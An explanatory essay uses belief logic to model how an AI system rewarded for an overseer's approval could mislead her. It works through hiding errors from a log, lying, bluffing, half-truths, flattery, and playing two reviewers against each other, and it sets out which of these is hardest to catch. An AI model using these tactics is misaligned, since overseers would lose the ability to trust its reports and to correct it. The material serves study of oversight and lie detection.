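# Epistemic Logic and the Gap Between Truth and an Overseer's Belief

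## Judging a system by what its overseer believes, and the logic of belief

Epistemic logic is the part of philosophical logic that deals with knowledge, belief and related notions. It adds operators for these attitudes to ordinary logic, so that a sentence such as "Ann believes that Ben knows the password" becomes a formula with exact truth conditions. Georg Henrik von Wright began its modern formal study in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) gave it the possible-worlds interpretation that most later work builds on, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). In the 1980s and 1990s, logicians extended it to groups of agents who reason about one another. The branch that studies belief, which unlike knowledge can be false, is called doxastic logic, or belief logic.

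False belief is also central to a problem in training artificial intelligence. Developers reward an AI system (A) for work that an overseer (O) judged to be good, and O may be mistaken. The overseer can be a person, a team or another model. The problem involves a fact, O's belief about the fact, and often A's belief about O's belief. Belief logic has a notation for all three.

### How feedback comes to reward belief

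In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers have used on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, a person compares two stretches of a system's behaviour and picks the one they think is better. An algorithm uses many such choices to infer a reward function, which gives behaviour a numerical score, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour that scores highly. Approval outside training works similarly, as when a customer accepts a finished program or an engineer signs off a change. In both cases, the facts affect the reward or approval only through the overseer's opinion of them.

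This does no harm while the opinion is correct. Let p stand for "the software is installed". If O believes p in exactly the cases where p is true, then a rule that rewards her belief and a rule that rewards the installation give the same rewards, and it makes no difference which one the developers use. The rules differ only when she is wrong. The first rule then rewards a failure that she takes for a success, or withholds reward from a success that she takes for a failure. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from a matching theorem about RLHF. If the evaluator sees the whole situation, and her choices follow its value up to a certain kind of random error, then unlimited comparisons determine the best behaviour. The paper itself studies evaluators who see only part of the situation.

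Overseers go wrong for at least two reasons. Some lack information. In an early simulated experiment, evaluators judging a robot hand from video sometimes believed it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rated the wrong movement highly. Other overseers have the information but cannot interpret it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its camera pictures and LiDAR (laser range) readings to a human. The human receives everything the drone receives but cannot interpret the laser data, so the drone may have a much better estimate of the shapes and distances around it. Either kind of mistake matters more in training than in an ordinary examination, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward.

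### Three worlds and their arrows

An agent might install software on a user's machine while its overseer sees only the log. Lang and colleagues use probabilities to analyse a case like this, in which the agent can discard error messages before they reach the log. A logical analysis needs only three possibilities. Each is a *possible world*, meaning a way things could be that settles all the facts of interest.

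| World | What happened | Log | System's arrow | Overseer's arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Software installed | Clean | w1 → w1 | w1 → w1 |
| w2 | Installation failed, error shown | Error | w2 → w2 | w2 → w2 |
| w3 | Installation failed, error hidden | Clean | w3 → w3 | w3 → w1 |

An arrow runs from one world to another if the agent considers the second possible when the first is actual. The system did the work and can tell the three outcomes apart, so each of its arrows goes from a world back to itself. The overseer reads the log. At w2 she sees the error and draws the right conclusion. At w1 she sees a clean log and correctly believes that the installation succeeded. At w3 the log looks the same as at w1, so she forms the same belief, and her arrow leads from the actual world, w3, to w1.

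A *Kripke model*, named after the logician Saul Kripke, consists of a set of worlds, a set of arrows for each agent, and a list of which basic facts hold at each world. This model lets us define a belief operator for each agent. B_O p means "the overseer believes that p", and B_A p means "the system believes that p".

*B_O p is true at a world w if and only if p is true at every world that O's arrows reach from w.*

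The same clause defines B_A p, with A's arrows in place of O's. Since B_O p is itself a formula, true at some worlds and false at others, another belief operator can stand in front of it. B_A B_O p means "the system believes that the overseer believes that p", and we evaluate it by following A's arrows first, then O's arrows from the worlds they reach.

Suppose that w3 is the actual world. Writing ¬p for "not p", five things hold there:

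1. **p is false.** The installation failed.
2. **B_A ¬p is true.** The system's only arrow from w3 leads back to w3, where p is false.
3. **B_O p is true.** The overseer's only arrow from w3 leads to w1, where p is true.
4. **B_A B_O p is true.** The system's arrow leads from w3 to w3, and B_O p holds at w3 by the previous step.
5. **B_O B_A p is true.** The overseer's arrow leads from w3 to w1. From w1 the system's only arrow returns to w1, where p is true, so B_A p holds at w1.

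The first three lines describe an overseer who is wrong and a system that is right. The fourth adds that the system is also right about her error. The fifth adds a second mistake, which is that she thinks the system shares her view of the installation. Nothing in her beliefs could alert her to either mistake. Her arrows from w1 and w3 lead to the same place, so any formula that begins with B_O has the same truth value at both worlds. A system rewarded for B_O p would therefore receive the reward at both w1 and w3, whereas a system rewarded for p would receive it only at w1.

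Beliefs about beliefs can also be false, and a model may need several worlds that agree on every ordinary fact to represent this. In a new world w4, the installation failed and the log is clean, as in w3, but a colleague has warned the overseer. Her arrow from w4 leads back to w4. The system has no information about the warning, so its arrow from w4 leads to w3. At w4 the overseer believes ¬p, while the system believes that she believes p. The machine and the log are in the same condition at w3 and w4, and only what the two agents believe differs.

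### Knowledge, belief and the KD45 axioms

So far the arrows could run in any pattern. Logicians usually restrict them, and each restriction corresponds to a principle about belief. The standard system is KD45, named after the labels of its four axioms. van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics*, use it as their logic of consistent belief. In the formulas below, φ and ψ stand for any statements, ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

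| Axiom | Formula | Reading | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | She believes what follows from her beliefs | None |
| D | ¬B(φ ∧ ¬φ) | She never believes a contradiction | At least one arrow leaves every world |
| 4 | Bφ → BBφ | If she believes something, she believes that she does | If u → v and v → w, then u → w |
| 5 | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | If she does not believe something, she believes that she does not | If u → v and u → w, then v → w |

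Both agents in the three-world model meet all four conditions. The overseer is therefore consistent and has a correct view of her own opinions, but she is still wrong about the software. KD45 describes a coherent believer whose beliefs may be false. It is also an idealisation, because K requires more reasoning than any human overseer can do, and under 4 and 5 she has complete access to her own mind. The assumption of complete access has some bearing on oversight, where an approval serves as her report of what she believes.

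Knowledge differs from belief by one further axiom, T, written Kφ → φ, which says that whatever an agent knows is true. (K here is the knowledge operator, not the axiom K in the table.) In terms of arrows, T requires every world to have an arrow to itself, so the agent never rules out the actual world. The overseer has no such arrow at w3, which is how she comes to believe something false there. Adding T to the other axioms gives S5, the usual logic of knowledge in computer science. For a single agent, Halpern and Pucella (2007) explain the difference without arrows in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. Given a set of worlds, KD45 requires only that the agent consider at least one of them possible, while S5 requires that she consider them all possible. She therefore always considers the actual world possible under S5, but may not under KD45.

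Under S5 the arrows sort the worlds into cells. The agent cannot tell the worlds within a cell apart, and no arrow runs between cells. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues provide a way to work out what the overseer *knows* in the installation example, as opposed to what she believes. They assume that agents believe whatever they know, and that agents know what they do and do not believe. On those assumptions the belief arrows determine the knowledge arrows. Two worlds share a cell whenever a chain of belief arrows connects them, in whichever direction the arrows point. Here w1 and w3 share a cell and w2 has its own, which matches the distinction between a clean log and an error.

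The overseer therefore does not know p even at w1, where the installation succeeded and she correctly believes it did, because w3 lies in the same cell. Her approval at w1 is correct partly by luck. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a theory of AI evaluation on such cells, and one of its first lemmas is that any verdict an evaluator computes from what she perceives must be the same throughout a cell. An overseer who has only the log must treat w1 and w3 alike. If she approved only when she knew p, she would reject the honest installation along with the concealed failure. To accept one and reject the other, she needs evidence that differs between them, such as a test run of the installed program.

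The cells show that a clean log is compatible with both success and hidden failure, but only the belief arrows show which of the two the overseer assumes. A suspicious overseer, whose arrows from w1 and w3 both led to w3, would have the same cells and the opposite belief. The system would gain nothing with her by hiding the error, and an honest success would go unrewarded. The failure at w3 therefore requires both an uninformative log and an overseer who takes a clean log to mean success.

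If agents believe whatever they know, combining S5 for knowledge with KD45 for belief implies that nobody can falsely believe that she knows something, as Frans Voorbraak pointed out in 1993. But an overseer can easily be sure that she knows the software works when it does not. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's system allows this. It drops axiom 5 for knowledge, so an agent can fail to know something without knowing that she fails to, and it adds the principle that whoever believes something also believes that she knows it. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* contains a proof that the part of Stalnaker's system that concerns belief alone is still exactly KD45. Changing the logic of knowledge in this way therefore leaves the usual logic of belief intact, and belief is the notion that matters for most questions about oversight, since an overseer decides whether to approve based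 on what she believes.

### Recording the failure, or finding it

The formula B_O p ∧ ¬p records the failure, and B_A B_O p adds that the system is aware of the overseer's belief. But the arrows in the example are stipulated. Someone who already knows that the error was hidden can draw them correctly, but an overseer who knew this would not need the model. Does the notation only record the failure, or does it also help anyone find or prevent it in a working system?

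Little work applies belief logic directly to AI oversight. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), a study of the logic of lying, remarked that applications of epistemic logic in artificial intelligence typically concern knowledge rather than belief. One recent exception is *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (Sulc and Naddour, 2025), in which six copies of a language model negotiated a $50,000 budget over twelve rounds, with one copy acting as a saboteur. A text classifier scored how far each utterance supported or contradicted the claim that the budget was fair. A trainable layer modelled on Kripke's semantics then turned the scores into a table of how much trust each agent deserved. In the hardest scenario, the saboteur drifted politely while an honest agent sounded aggressive. The full system identified the saboteur in 12 of 15 runs, compared with 3 for a language model that read the transcript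 and 13 for the classifier without the logical layer. Sulc and Naddour credit the improvement to the classifier, and the layer mainly contributed a table that an analyst can inspect. Their belief operator also tracked whether each agent's stance was coherent, not what one agent believed about another's beliefs.

There is so little direct evidence that an answer has to draw on several literatures that seldom refer to one another. Logicians have spent years defining lies, bluffs and deception in terms of belief, and *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) surveys their definitions. Machine learning researchers have described the same gap between truth and approval, with Lang and colleagues using probabilities and rewards and Friedl and colleagues using causal diagrams. Complexity theorists study how a weak judge can check a much stronger party,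 and experimenters test whether language models represent anyone's beliefs, including their own.

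## Oversight failures written as belief formulas

In the installation example, the overseer formed her belief from a log. She will usually also have the system's own account of its work, so the notation includes S_A p, which means "the system asserts to the overseer that p". Combining this operator with the two belief operators gives a formula for each common way a report can mislead her. The *depth* of a formula is the largest number of nested belief operators in it, so B_O p has depth 1 and B_A B_O p has depth 2.

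| Failure | Formula | Depth | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared honest error | S_A p ∧ B_A p ∧ B_O p ∧ ¬p | 1 | A test of p |
| Successful lie | S_A p ∧ B_A ¬p ∧ B_O p | 1 | A test of p if p is false, plus evidence of what the system believes |
| Lie that happens to be true | S_A p ∧ B_A ¬p ∧ p | 1 | Only evidence of what the system believes |
| Bluff | S_A p ∧ ¬B_A p ∧ ¬B_A ¬p | 1 | Evidence that the system had no grounds for either belief |
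| Half-truth | S_A q ∧ B_A q ∧ B_A ¬p ∧ ¬S_A ¬p ∧ B_A B_O(q → p) ∧ B_O p | 2 | A test of p, but not a test of q |
| Flattery | S_A p ∧ B_A ¬p ∧ B_A B_O p | 2 | A test of p if p is false, plus evidence of what the system believes about the overseer |
| Error about the system's mind | B_O B_A p ∧ ¬B_A p | 2 | Only evidence of what the system believes |

A shared honest error and a successful lie can put the overseer in the same position. She hears p, believes p and is wrong. The two cases differ only in whether the system believes what it reports. A test of the software would expose the false claim in either case but would not show which had occurred. The difference matters because better instruments would help a system that was honestly wrong but would not stop one from lying.

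A report can fit the formula for a lie even when p is true. Suppose an agent believes that it has wrecked the installation and reports success anyway, but an automatic retry has installed the software. Every test of the software passes, and no check on outcomes can reveal the lie. The overseer is correct to approve the result, but she has rewarded the agent for reporting the opposite of what it believed.

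An agent that reports passing tests it never ran may have no belief either way about the result. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* calls this bluffing. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for a closely related attitude, indifference to the truth of what one is saying. In KD45, an agent has complete access to its own beliefs. It always knows whether it believes p, so it cannot be undecided about the statement "I believe that p". If it has no opinion on p, it is bluffing when it says "p" but lying when it says "I believe that p". An overseer could therefore turn a bluff into a lie by asking what the system believes, provided that the system has this access to its own beliefs.

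The half-truth needs a second sentence, q. Let q be "the log shows no errors", which is true at w3, where the agent has hidden the error. The agent believes q. It also believes that the installation failed, but doesn't mention this and expects the overseer to infer from the clean log that the installation works. She can check every sentence in the report and find nothing wrong. The formula has depth 2 because the half-truth depends on the agent's belief about how she will reason.

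A flatterer tells the overseer what it thinks she already believes. Its belief about her, B_A B_O p, can be false, as at w4, where a colleague had warned her without the system's knowledge, and the flattery would then fail. The formula also has to describe the moment before the report, because after any successful lie the liar will normally believe that the hearer believes p, and a flatterer and an ordinary successful liar would then satisfy the same formula.

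The last failure in the table can occur without a report from the system. The overseer believes that the system believes p, but the system does not believe p. She may be right about p itself, which makes the error easy to miss, but the error still affects how much she will trust the system's next report.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

Under KD45, a speaker can always tell its own lies from its own mistakes, because it has access to what it believes. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* points out that the hearer cannot, since she may be wrong both about p and about what the speaker believes about p. If she believes ¬p ∧ B_A p, she will treat a report of p as a mistake, and if she believes B_A ¬p, she will treat it as a lie. The logic does not guarantee that either judgement is correct.

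She can do better if she knows what evidence the speaker had. The same paper illustrates this with an old riddle. Anne and Bill each receive a natural number, and both know that the two numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says, "I know your number." Bill reasons that she has either 2 or 4, and that in either case she could not tell whether his number is one higher or one lower than hers. Only someone with 0 could know the other number at once, so he knows that she is lying, although he still does not know her number. Anne could not have predicted this because, for all she knew, Bill had 1 and would have believed her and concluded that she had 0.

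Bill catches the lie because the rules tell him what Anne could have seen. An overseer can likewise know what an agent could have seen if she controls its inputs and keeps a record of them. If the record shows that the agent read an error message before it reported success, she has evidence of a lie, which she could not get from any test of the software. If it shows that the agent never opened the test results, she has evidence of a bluff.

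### How logicians define lying and deception

Philosophers have disputed the definition of lying since Augustine wrote about it around AD 395. Sakama (2011), in *Logical Definitions of Lying*, translated twelve of their definitions into one modal logic in order to compare them. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, use two that the philosopher James Mahon judged to be the best. They need one further operator, I_A, for what the system intends. In the notation used here, their first definition is:

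*S_A p ∧ B_A ¬p ∧ I_A B_O p*

Under the first definition, a speaker lies by asserting p while believing that p is false and intending the hearer to believe p. The second definition replaces that intention with I_A B_O B_A p, so the speaker only intends the hearer to think that the speaker believes p. Mahon's example is a crime boss who has discovered that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent. The boss tells this man that there are no informants in the organisation. The agent won't believe him, but the boss can hope that the agent will think he doesn't know. Similarly, a system whose overseer has already seen the failed test cannot persuade her that the test passed, but by reporting a pass it might persuade her that it made an honest mistake.

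Neither definition requires the lie to succeed. *The Formal-Logical Characterisation* of 2016 explains why with the example of an estate agent who praises the quality of a wooden floor to a customer who happens to be a skilled carpenter. The carpenter is not fooled, but he would still say the agent lied. But "deceive" is a verb of achievement, like "persuade", so it applies only once someone has a false belief. The distinction is useful in oversight because a failed lie is evidence about the system even though it did no damage, while a successful deception means the overseer gave approval on false grounds.

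Most definitions do not require the statement to be false either. Augustine held that a man can lie by saying something true if he thinks it is false. The simplest definition of a lie in Caminada's *Truth, Lies and BS* uses knowledge instead of belief, so that the speaker utters p and knows that ¬p. Whatever an agent knows is true, so p must be false, which excludes Augustine's case. Under this definition, the agent that reported success while the retry was fixing its failed installation did not lie. Sakama and colleagues consider a requirement of falsity too strong. The definition based on belief is also more useful for oversight, because the purpose of detecting lies is to learn how a system's reports relate to its beliefs, whether or not the reports happen to be true.

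Whether lying requires an intention to deceive is harder to settle. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* leaves intention out and counts any assertion of p by a speaker who believes ¬p as a lie. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* objects that jokes and play-acting would then count as lies, and lists five conditions for a correct definition. There must be a statement and an addressee, the speaker must believe the statement is false and intend to deceive, and the definition must not require the deception to succeed. Of the modal formulas for lying that it reviews, only the first of the two definitions above, from an earlier paper by Sakama and others, meets all five conditions.

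Belief operators alone cannot define deception, because they cannot express intentions or causes. Barry O'Neill proposes that a speaker deceives a hearer when the speaker believes ¬p and intends the hearer to believe p, and the hearer does believe p. Suppose an agent believes that the software doesn't work and reports to its overseer that it does, but she ignores the report and relies on a colleague who is honestly mistaken. Under O'Neill's formula, the agent has deceived her, although nothing it did affected her belief. Sakama and colleagues therefore add a causal connective, so that deception by lying requires the lie to cause the hearer's belief. Intention can also be defined in terms of causes, but that definition still needs more than belief operators.

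The original example at w3 falls outside the definition of lying for another reason. The agent suppressed an error message and asserted nothing. It may have deceived the overseer, as an estate agent may deceive a customer by dressing like an expert, but it did not lie in the usual sense. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* suggests when silence should count as a statement. If everyone knows that an agent must act in a certain situation, the agent's inaction conveys that the situation has not arisen. So if an overseer instructs a system to report every error and makes sure that it has understood, the overseer can treat a missing report as the assertion "there were no errors", and concealing an error is then a lie.

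Sakama and colleagues also prove that any assertion the speaker wants the hearer to believe is either sincere, a lie or an intentional bluff. A half-truth counts as sincere because the speaker believes the sentence it utters, so a detector that perfectly identified insincere sentences would pass every half-truth. They show that joining a lie to a sincere statement makes the conjunction a lie, but that a conjunction can be a lie without every part being a lie. An overseer who learns that a ten-point report is a lie as a whole therefore still has to find out which points the system disbelieved.

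Their paper ends its formal part with maxims for dishonest agents. An agent should never lie if a bluff would achieve its objective, should neither lie nor bluff if withholding information would be enough, and should prefer a half-truth to all of these. The ranking is based on how far each method departs from what the speaker believes, and someone caught in a half-truth can perhaps still be trusted not to lie. An overseer has reason to rank the methods differently, because all of them can leave her with the same false belief, and a half-truth is the one she is least likely to catch by checking a report sentence by sentence.

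For lies told to achieve an objective, the same paper adds the condition that the speaker does not already believe that the hearer holds the desired belief. Otherwise, it argues, there would be no reason to lie. Flattery violates this condition. A system rewarded for approval can have a reason to assert what the overseer already believes, because it might lose the reward by disagreeing, even if agreeing does not change her beliefs.

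### How a report changes belief

These formulas each describe a single moment. Dynamic epistemic logic adds operators for events that change beliefs, and it treats each event as an operation on a Kripke model. The simplest event is a *truthful public announcement*, in which a source that everyone trusts announces a true statement p. The update deletes every world where p is false, so everyone then believes p.

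Deleting worlds cannot represent a lie. When the statement is false, the deletion would remove the actual world. There is also a deeper obstacle. To deceive an agent who so far has only true beliefs, the update must remove her arrow from the actual world to itself, and deleting other worlds cannot do that. The alternative is to keep all the worlds and delete arrows. After a *believed announcement* of p, each hearer keeps only the arrows that end at worlds where p is true. The result does not depend on whether p is true at the actual world, so one operation serves for both a truthful announcement and a lie. Writing [!p] for "after a truthful announcement of p" and [¡p] for "after a lying announcement of p", the relation between them is:

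*[¡p] B_O ψ ↔ (¬p → B_O [!p] ψ)*

In words, if p is false, the hearer believes ψ after the lie exactly when she believed beforehand that a truthful announcement of p would make ψ true. This holds because she treats the lie as a truthful announcement.

This version leaves the speaker out of the model. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* changes the rule for cases where the system itself speaks. The system's arrows do not change, because it does not come to believe its own lie. The overseer keeps only the arrows that end at worlds where *the system believes* p, because she takes its report to be sincere.

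We can apply the update to the three worlds of the installation example, this time with a more cautious overseer. When she sees a clean log, she thinks the installation may have succeeded or may have failed with a hidden error. The system then reports, "The software is installed." Each of the system's arrows leads from a world back to itself, so B_A p is true only at w1.

| World | Overseer's arrows before the report | Overseer's arrows after the report |
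|---|---|---|
| w1: installed, clean log | to w1 and w3 | to w1 |
| w2: failed, error in log | to w2 | none |
| w3: failed, error hidden | to w1 and w3 | to w1 |

The report is honest at w1, where the overseer gains a true belief, and a lie at w3, where she gains a false one. Her arrows at these two worlds now match those of the overseer in the original example. At w3 the lie also gives her a second false belief, B_A p, because the system believes p at w1, the only world she still considers possible. An overseer who believes a lie about the software is therefore always wrong about what the system believes as well.

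At w2 the overseer has no arrows left, so no world remains that could count against any belief. She now believes p, ¬p and everything else, and axiom D no longer holds. This happens because she had seen the error and was certain that the system had seen it too, so she considered no world possible in which the report was sincere.

van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, in *On the Logic of Lying*, prove when this happens for announcements by a speaker outside the model. A hearer's beliefs become inconsistent after an announcement of p exactly when she already believed ¬p. The proof follows from the deletion rule, since she loses all her arrows if and only if every one of them led to a world where p was false. With the system as speaker, the corresponding condition is that she already believed that the system did not believe p. The problem is therefore not peculiar to lies. An overseer who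 had wrongly concluded from a clean log that the system was hiding a failure would end up with inconsistent beliefs when it honestly reported success.

### Credulous and sceptical overseers

No real overseer comes to believe everything because of one surprising report. The collapse follows from assuming a *credulous* hearer, who accepts whatever she hears, even when it contradicts what she already believes. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* describes two other kinds of hearer.

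A *sceptical* hearer rejects any statement that contradicts what she already believes. At w2 she would keep her arrow and go on believing, correctly, that the installation failed. But her scepticism also protects false beliefs. If she is sure that a clean log conceals a failure, she will reject an honest report of success at w1. Rejecting a report can still change some of her beliefs. In the number riddle, a sceptical Bill does not accept that Anne knows his number, but he has some reason to think that she holds 2 and not 4, since with 4 she would have known that he could not believe her. If the hearer thinks that the speaker may be sincere, she may also put the statement down to an honest mistake. If the speaker was lying, the hearer then avoids believing the lie but wrongly believes that the speaker was mistaken.

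A *revising* hearer ranks the possible worlds by plausibility and believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. A report can change the ranking, so she can give up an old belief without contradiction. Suppose she has a clean log and considers a hidden failure more plausible than success. When the system reports success, she moves w1 to the top of her ranking. This corrects her belief if the installation succeeded, but if it failed, the lie replaces a true belief with a false one, which could not have happened to her as a sceptic. The same lie cannot deceive her at w2, because the error message there has ruled out every world with a working installation, rather than just making those worlds less plausible.

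All three hearers are willing to treat at least some reports as sincere. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues contrast them with the players of a simplified version of Liar's Dice. Each of two players stakes one euro. The first tosses a coin in secret and wins on heads. She can announce tails and lose her stake, or announce heads and add another euro. Her opponent must then give up or add a euro to challenge the claim. In the best strategies, the first player lies about one third of her tails, and the second challenges two thirds of the claims of heads. The first player then gains a third of a euro per round on average. If she never lied, her opponent could reduce her average gain to zero by giving up whenever she announced heads.

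In their logical model of the game, an announcement does not change the opponent's beliefs about the coin, so it cannot mislead him. They attribute the difference to the rule each party thinks the other is following. People in public life assume that speakers follow the rule "only speak the truth", while everyone in the game knows that the rule is "say anything that improves your payoff". A system trained on approval may follow something closer to the second rule, while an overseer who takes its reports at face value is assuming the first.

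The game also shows where this kind of logic is too coarse, as its inventors concede. With the best strategies, three quarters of the claims of heads are true. A rational opponent would use that figure, but a model in which he either believes a claim or does not cannot represent it.

### Lies that come true

Some statements are false when the speaker makes them and become true because the hearer accepts them. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018), in *True Lies*, study these in the logic of believed announcements, where a lie is simply an announcement of something false. A formula φ is a *true lie* if it satisfies the following principle in every model:

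*¬φ → [φ]φ*

Here [φ] means "after a believed announcement of φ". The reverse effect, where a true statement becomes false once the hearer believes it, was already well known. For example, "The software works and you do not believe it" can be true when said, but it becomes false if the hearer comes to believe that the software works.

Suppose a system tells its overseer, "You already trust this result", when she has not made up her mind. The statement is B_O p, and it is false. In KD45, accepting the lie makes it true, but only by making her beliefs inconsistent. By axiom 5, she believes that she does not believe p, so B_O p is false at every world she considers possible. Accepting the statement therefore deletes all her arrows, and she then believes both p and ¬p. A sceptical overseer would reject the statement because it contradicts what she already believes about her own mind.

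A small change makes the lie believable. The system says, "Either this result is correct or you already trust it", which is p ∨ B_O p, where ∨ means "or". At w3, the installation failed and the cautious overseer has no opinion, so both halves are false. She can tell that she doesn't already trust the result, so she infers that it must be correct. Her arrow to w3 disappears and her arrow to w1 remains. She now trusts the result, which makes the second half true and therefore the whole statement true. Her beliefs are consistent and she reasons correctly throughout, but she wrongly assumes that the system is sincere.

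This effect depends on her access to her own beliefs. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that if the arrows need not satisfy any conditions, the only true lies are trivial formulas that can never be false. The effect also limits what an overseer can learn by checking the statement afterwards. By then, "Either this result is correct or you already trust it" is true, although the installation still does not work. She would have to test p on its own or recover what she believed before she read the report.

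Lies can also come true by changing the facts. In a story that *True Lies* adapts from a Chinese folk tale, a host wants two friends to attend her party. Each will go only if the other does, and neither plans to. She tells each in private that the other is coming, and both decide to go. The same could happen with two reviewers who will each approve a change if they believe the other will. An agent that tells each reviewer that the other is going to approve, before either has decided, may get both approvals. When the reviewers later compare notes, they will find that both statements were correct, and only a record of what each had intended at the time would show that the agent had lied.

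## Why an overseer in standard belief logic cannot doubt her own beliefs

The overseer at w3 believes that the software works, and she is wrong. She might try to guard against such mistakes by reminding herself that some of her beliefs could be false. KD45 leaves her no room to do so, because it contains the following theorem for every statement p:

*B_O(B_O p → p)*

In words, the overseer believes that if she believes p, then p is true. Axiom T guarantees that what an agent knows is true, whereas this theorem guarantees only that the overseer believes her beliefs are true.

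The proof needs only axiom 5, which requires that if there are arrows u → v and u → w, then there is also an arrow v → w. Since v and w can be the same world, it follows that if u → v, then v → v. So every world v that the overseer considers possible has an arrow to itself. If B_O p is true at v, then p is true at every world her arrows reach from v, including v itself. Therefore B_O p → p holds at every world she considers possible.

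In the installation example, B_O p → p is false at w3, but the overseer does not consider w3 possible. Her only arrow leads to w1, where p is true and she believes it.

Axiom 5 only requires people to notice when they lack a belief, but this is enough to stop the overseer from doubting her own beliefs. Suppose she considered it possible that she believes p and p is false. She would then consider it possible that p is false, so she would not believe p. By axiom 5 she would believe that she doesn't believe p, so she could not consider it possible that she does, contrary to the supposition. The logician Raymond Smullyan called an agent who satisfies the theorem "conceited". Rieger (2015), in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, counts the theorem against KD45, because even an ideal reasoner can meet misleading evidence and ought to be aware of this.

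### Moore's paradox

The overseer can never believe "I believe p, and p is false", which is B_O p ∧ ¬p. By the theorem she already believes that this statement is false, and axiom D prevents her from also believing that it is true. Yet the statement is true at w3, and the system believes it there. An auditor could believe it too, and so could the overseer a week later, about her past belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes such statements as *blindspots*, which are consistent statements that a particular person cannot rationally believe at a particular time. Evidence that the installation failed can persuade an auditor that the overseer is mistaken, but if it persuades the overseer, she stops believing p and is no longer mistaken.

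G. E. Moore drew attention to such statements in 1942 with the example "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did". On the *omissive* reading, the speaker does not believe that he went (p ∧ ¬Bp), and on the *commissive* reading, he believes that he did not go (p ∧ B¬p). The overseer's blindspot is commissive, with p standing for "the installation failed". Rieger and Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, work out which axioms exclude which beliefs. All four logics below include axioms K and D.

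| Logic | Is B(Bp → p) a theorem? | Can she believe "p, but I don't believe p"? | Can she believe "I believe p, but p is false"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KD | No | Yes | Yes |
| KD5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| KD4 | No | No | No |
| KD45 | Yes | No | No |

Neither kind of Moore belief can be true while someone holds it, even in KD. A person who believes "p, but I don't believe p" believes p, which makes the second half false. Rieger argues that this is why such beliefs are irrational, and that poor introspection has little to do with it. He identifies the weakest extension of KD that excludes every consistent statement of this kind. It adds one principle, that someone who believes she doesn't believe p is right about that.

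The earlier example, "The software works and you do not believe it", is an omissive Moore statement addressed to someone else, and it becomes false once the hearer accepts it. In *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic*, Holliday and Icard call such statements self-refuting and show that, for a single agent in S5, self-refutation always results from a Moore-like effect.

### A hundred approvals

Suppose the overseer has approved 100 changes to a program and believes of each one that it works. In KD45 she believes everything that follows from her beliefs, so she believes that all 100 changes work. By axiom D she cannot also believe that at least one of them doesn't.

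This is the *preface paradox*, which D. C. Makinson published in 1965. His example was a mathematics textbook whose author, Raymond Wilder, apologised in the preface for its errors, although he presumably believed each statement he had made. A later reprint contained three pages of corrections.

Probability supports Wilder. If each approval has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. The overseer ought to think it more likely than not that she has approved something faulty, but in KD45 she believes that she has not. The 63% figure depends on the errors being independent. If a single misunderstanding would make all 100 approvals wrong together, the chance of any error could be as low as 1%.

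Setting a threshold for belief does not remove the conflict. Suppose she believes whatever is at least 99% probable. After 459 independent approvals, each 99% likely to be right, she would believe that each one was right and also that at least one was wrong. Henry Kyburg found the same problem in 1961 using a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so a person with this threshold believes that each ticket will lose but is sure that one will win. Kyburg concluded that a rational person can believe p and believe q without believing "p and q".

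In KD45, the overseer can still admit to some ignorance. Yamada shows that an agent can believe a disjunction of two omissive Moore statements, such as "Either the first file has a fault and I don't believe it does, or the second file has a fault and I don't believe it does". The overseer can believe this if she knows that one of the files is faulty but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the author's preface as a long disjunction of blindspots, and says that disjunctions of blindspots are normally believable. But the blindspots in the preface are commissive ("I falsely believe p₁, or I falsely believe p₂", and so on). In KD45 each part is false at every world the overseer considers possible, so the whole disjunction is false there too and she cannot believe it. She can therefore believe that she has missed a fault, but not that she has wrongly approved something.

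### Three repairs and their costs

Dropping axiom 5 leaves KD4, a logic equivalent to the one Hintikka used to treat Moore's paradox in 1962. B_O(B_O p → p) is then no longer a theorem, but it still holds whenever the overseer believes p. In that case p is true at every world she considers possible, so B_O p → p is true at all of them too, and this follows without any axiom about introspection. Without axiom 5, she can consider it possible that she falsely believes a statement, but only if she does not in fact believe it. The preface paradox remains, since it depends on axioms K and D. Dropping axiom 5 also means that she may lack an opinion without realising it.

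Another option is to use degrees of belief. The overseer can then be 99% confident in each approval and 63% confident that at least one is wrong, without inconsistency. But she can no longer freely combine her conclusions. If a product needs all 100 components to work, 99% confidence in each component gives her only 37% confidence in the product, so she has to keep track of how many uncertain steps an argument contains. Giving up the step from "p" and "q" to "p and q" does not by itself turn belief into high probability. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* studies a logic that gives up this step along with both introspection axioms. This logic still excludes the omissive Moore belief, and its belief operator has no probabilistic interpretation.

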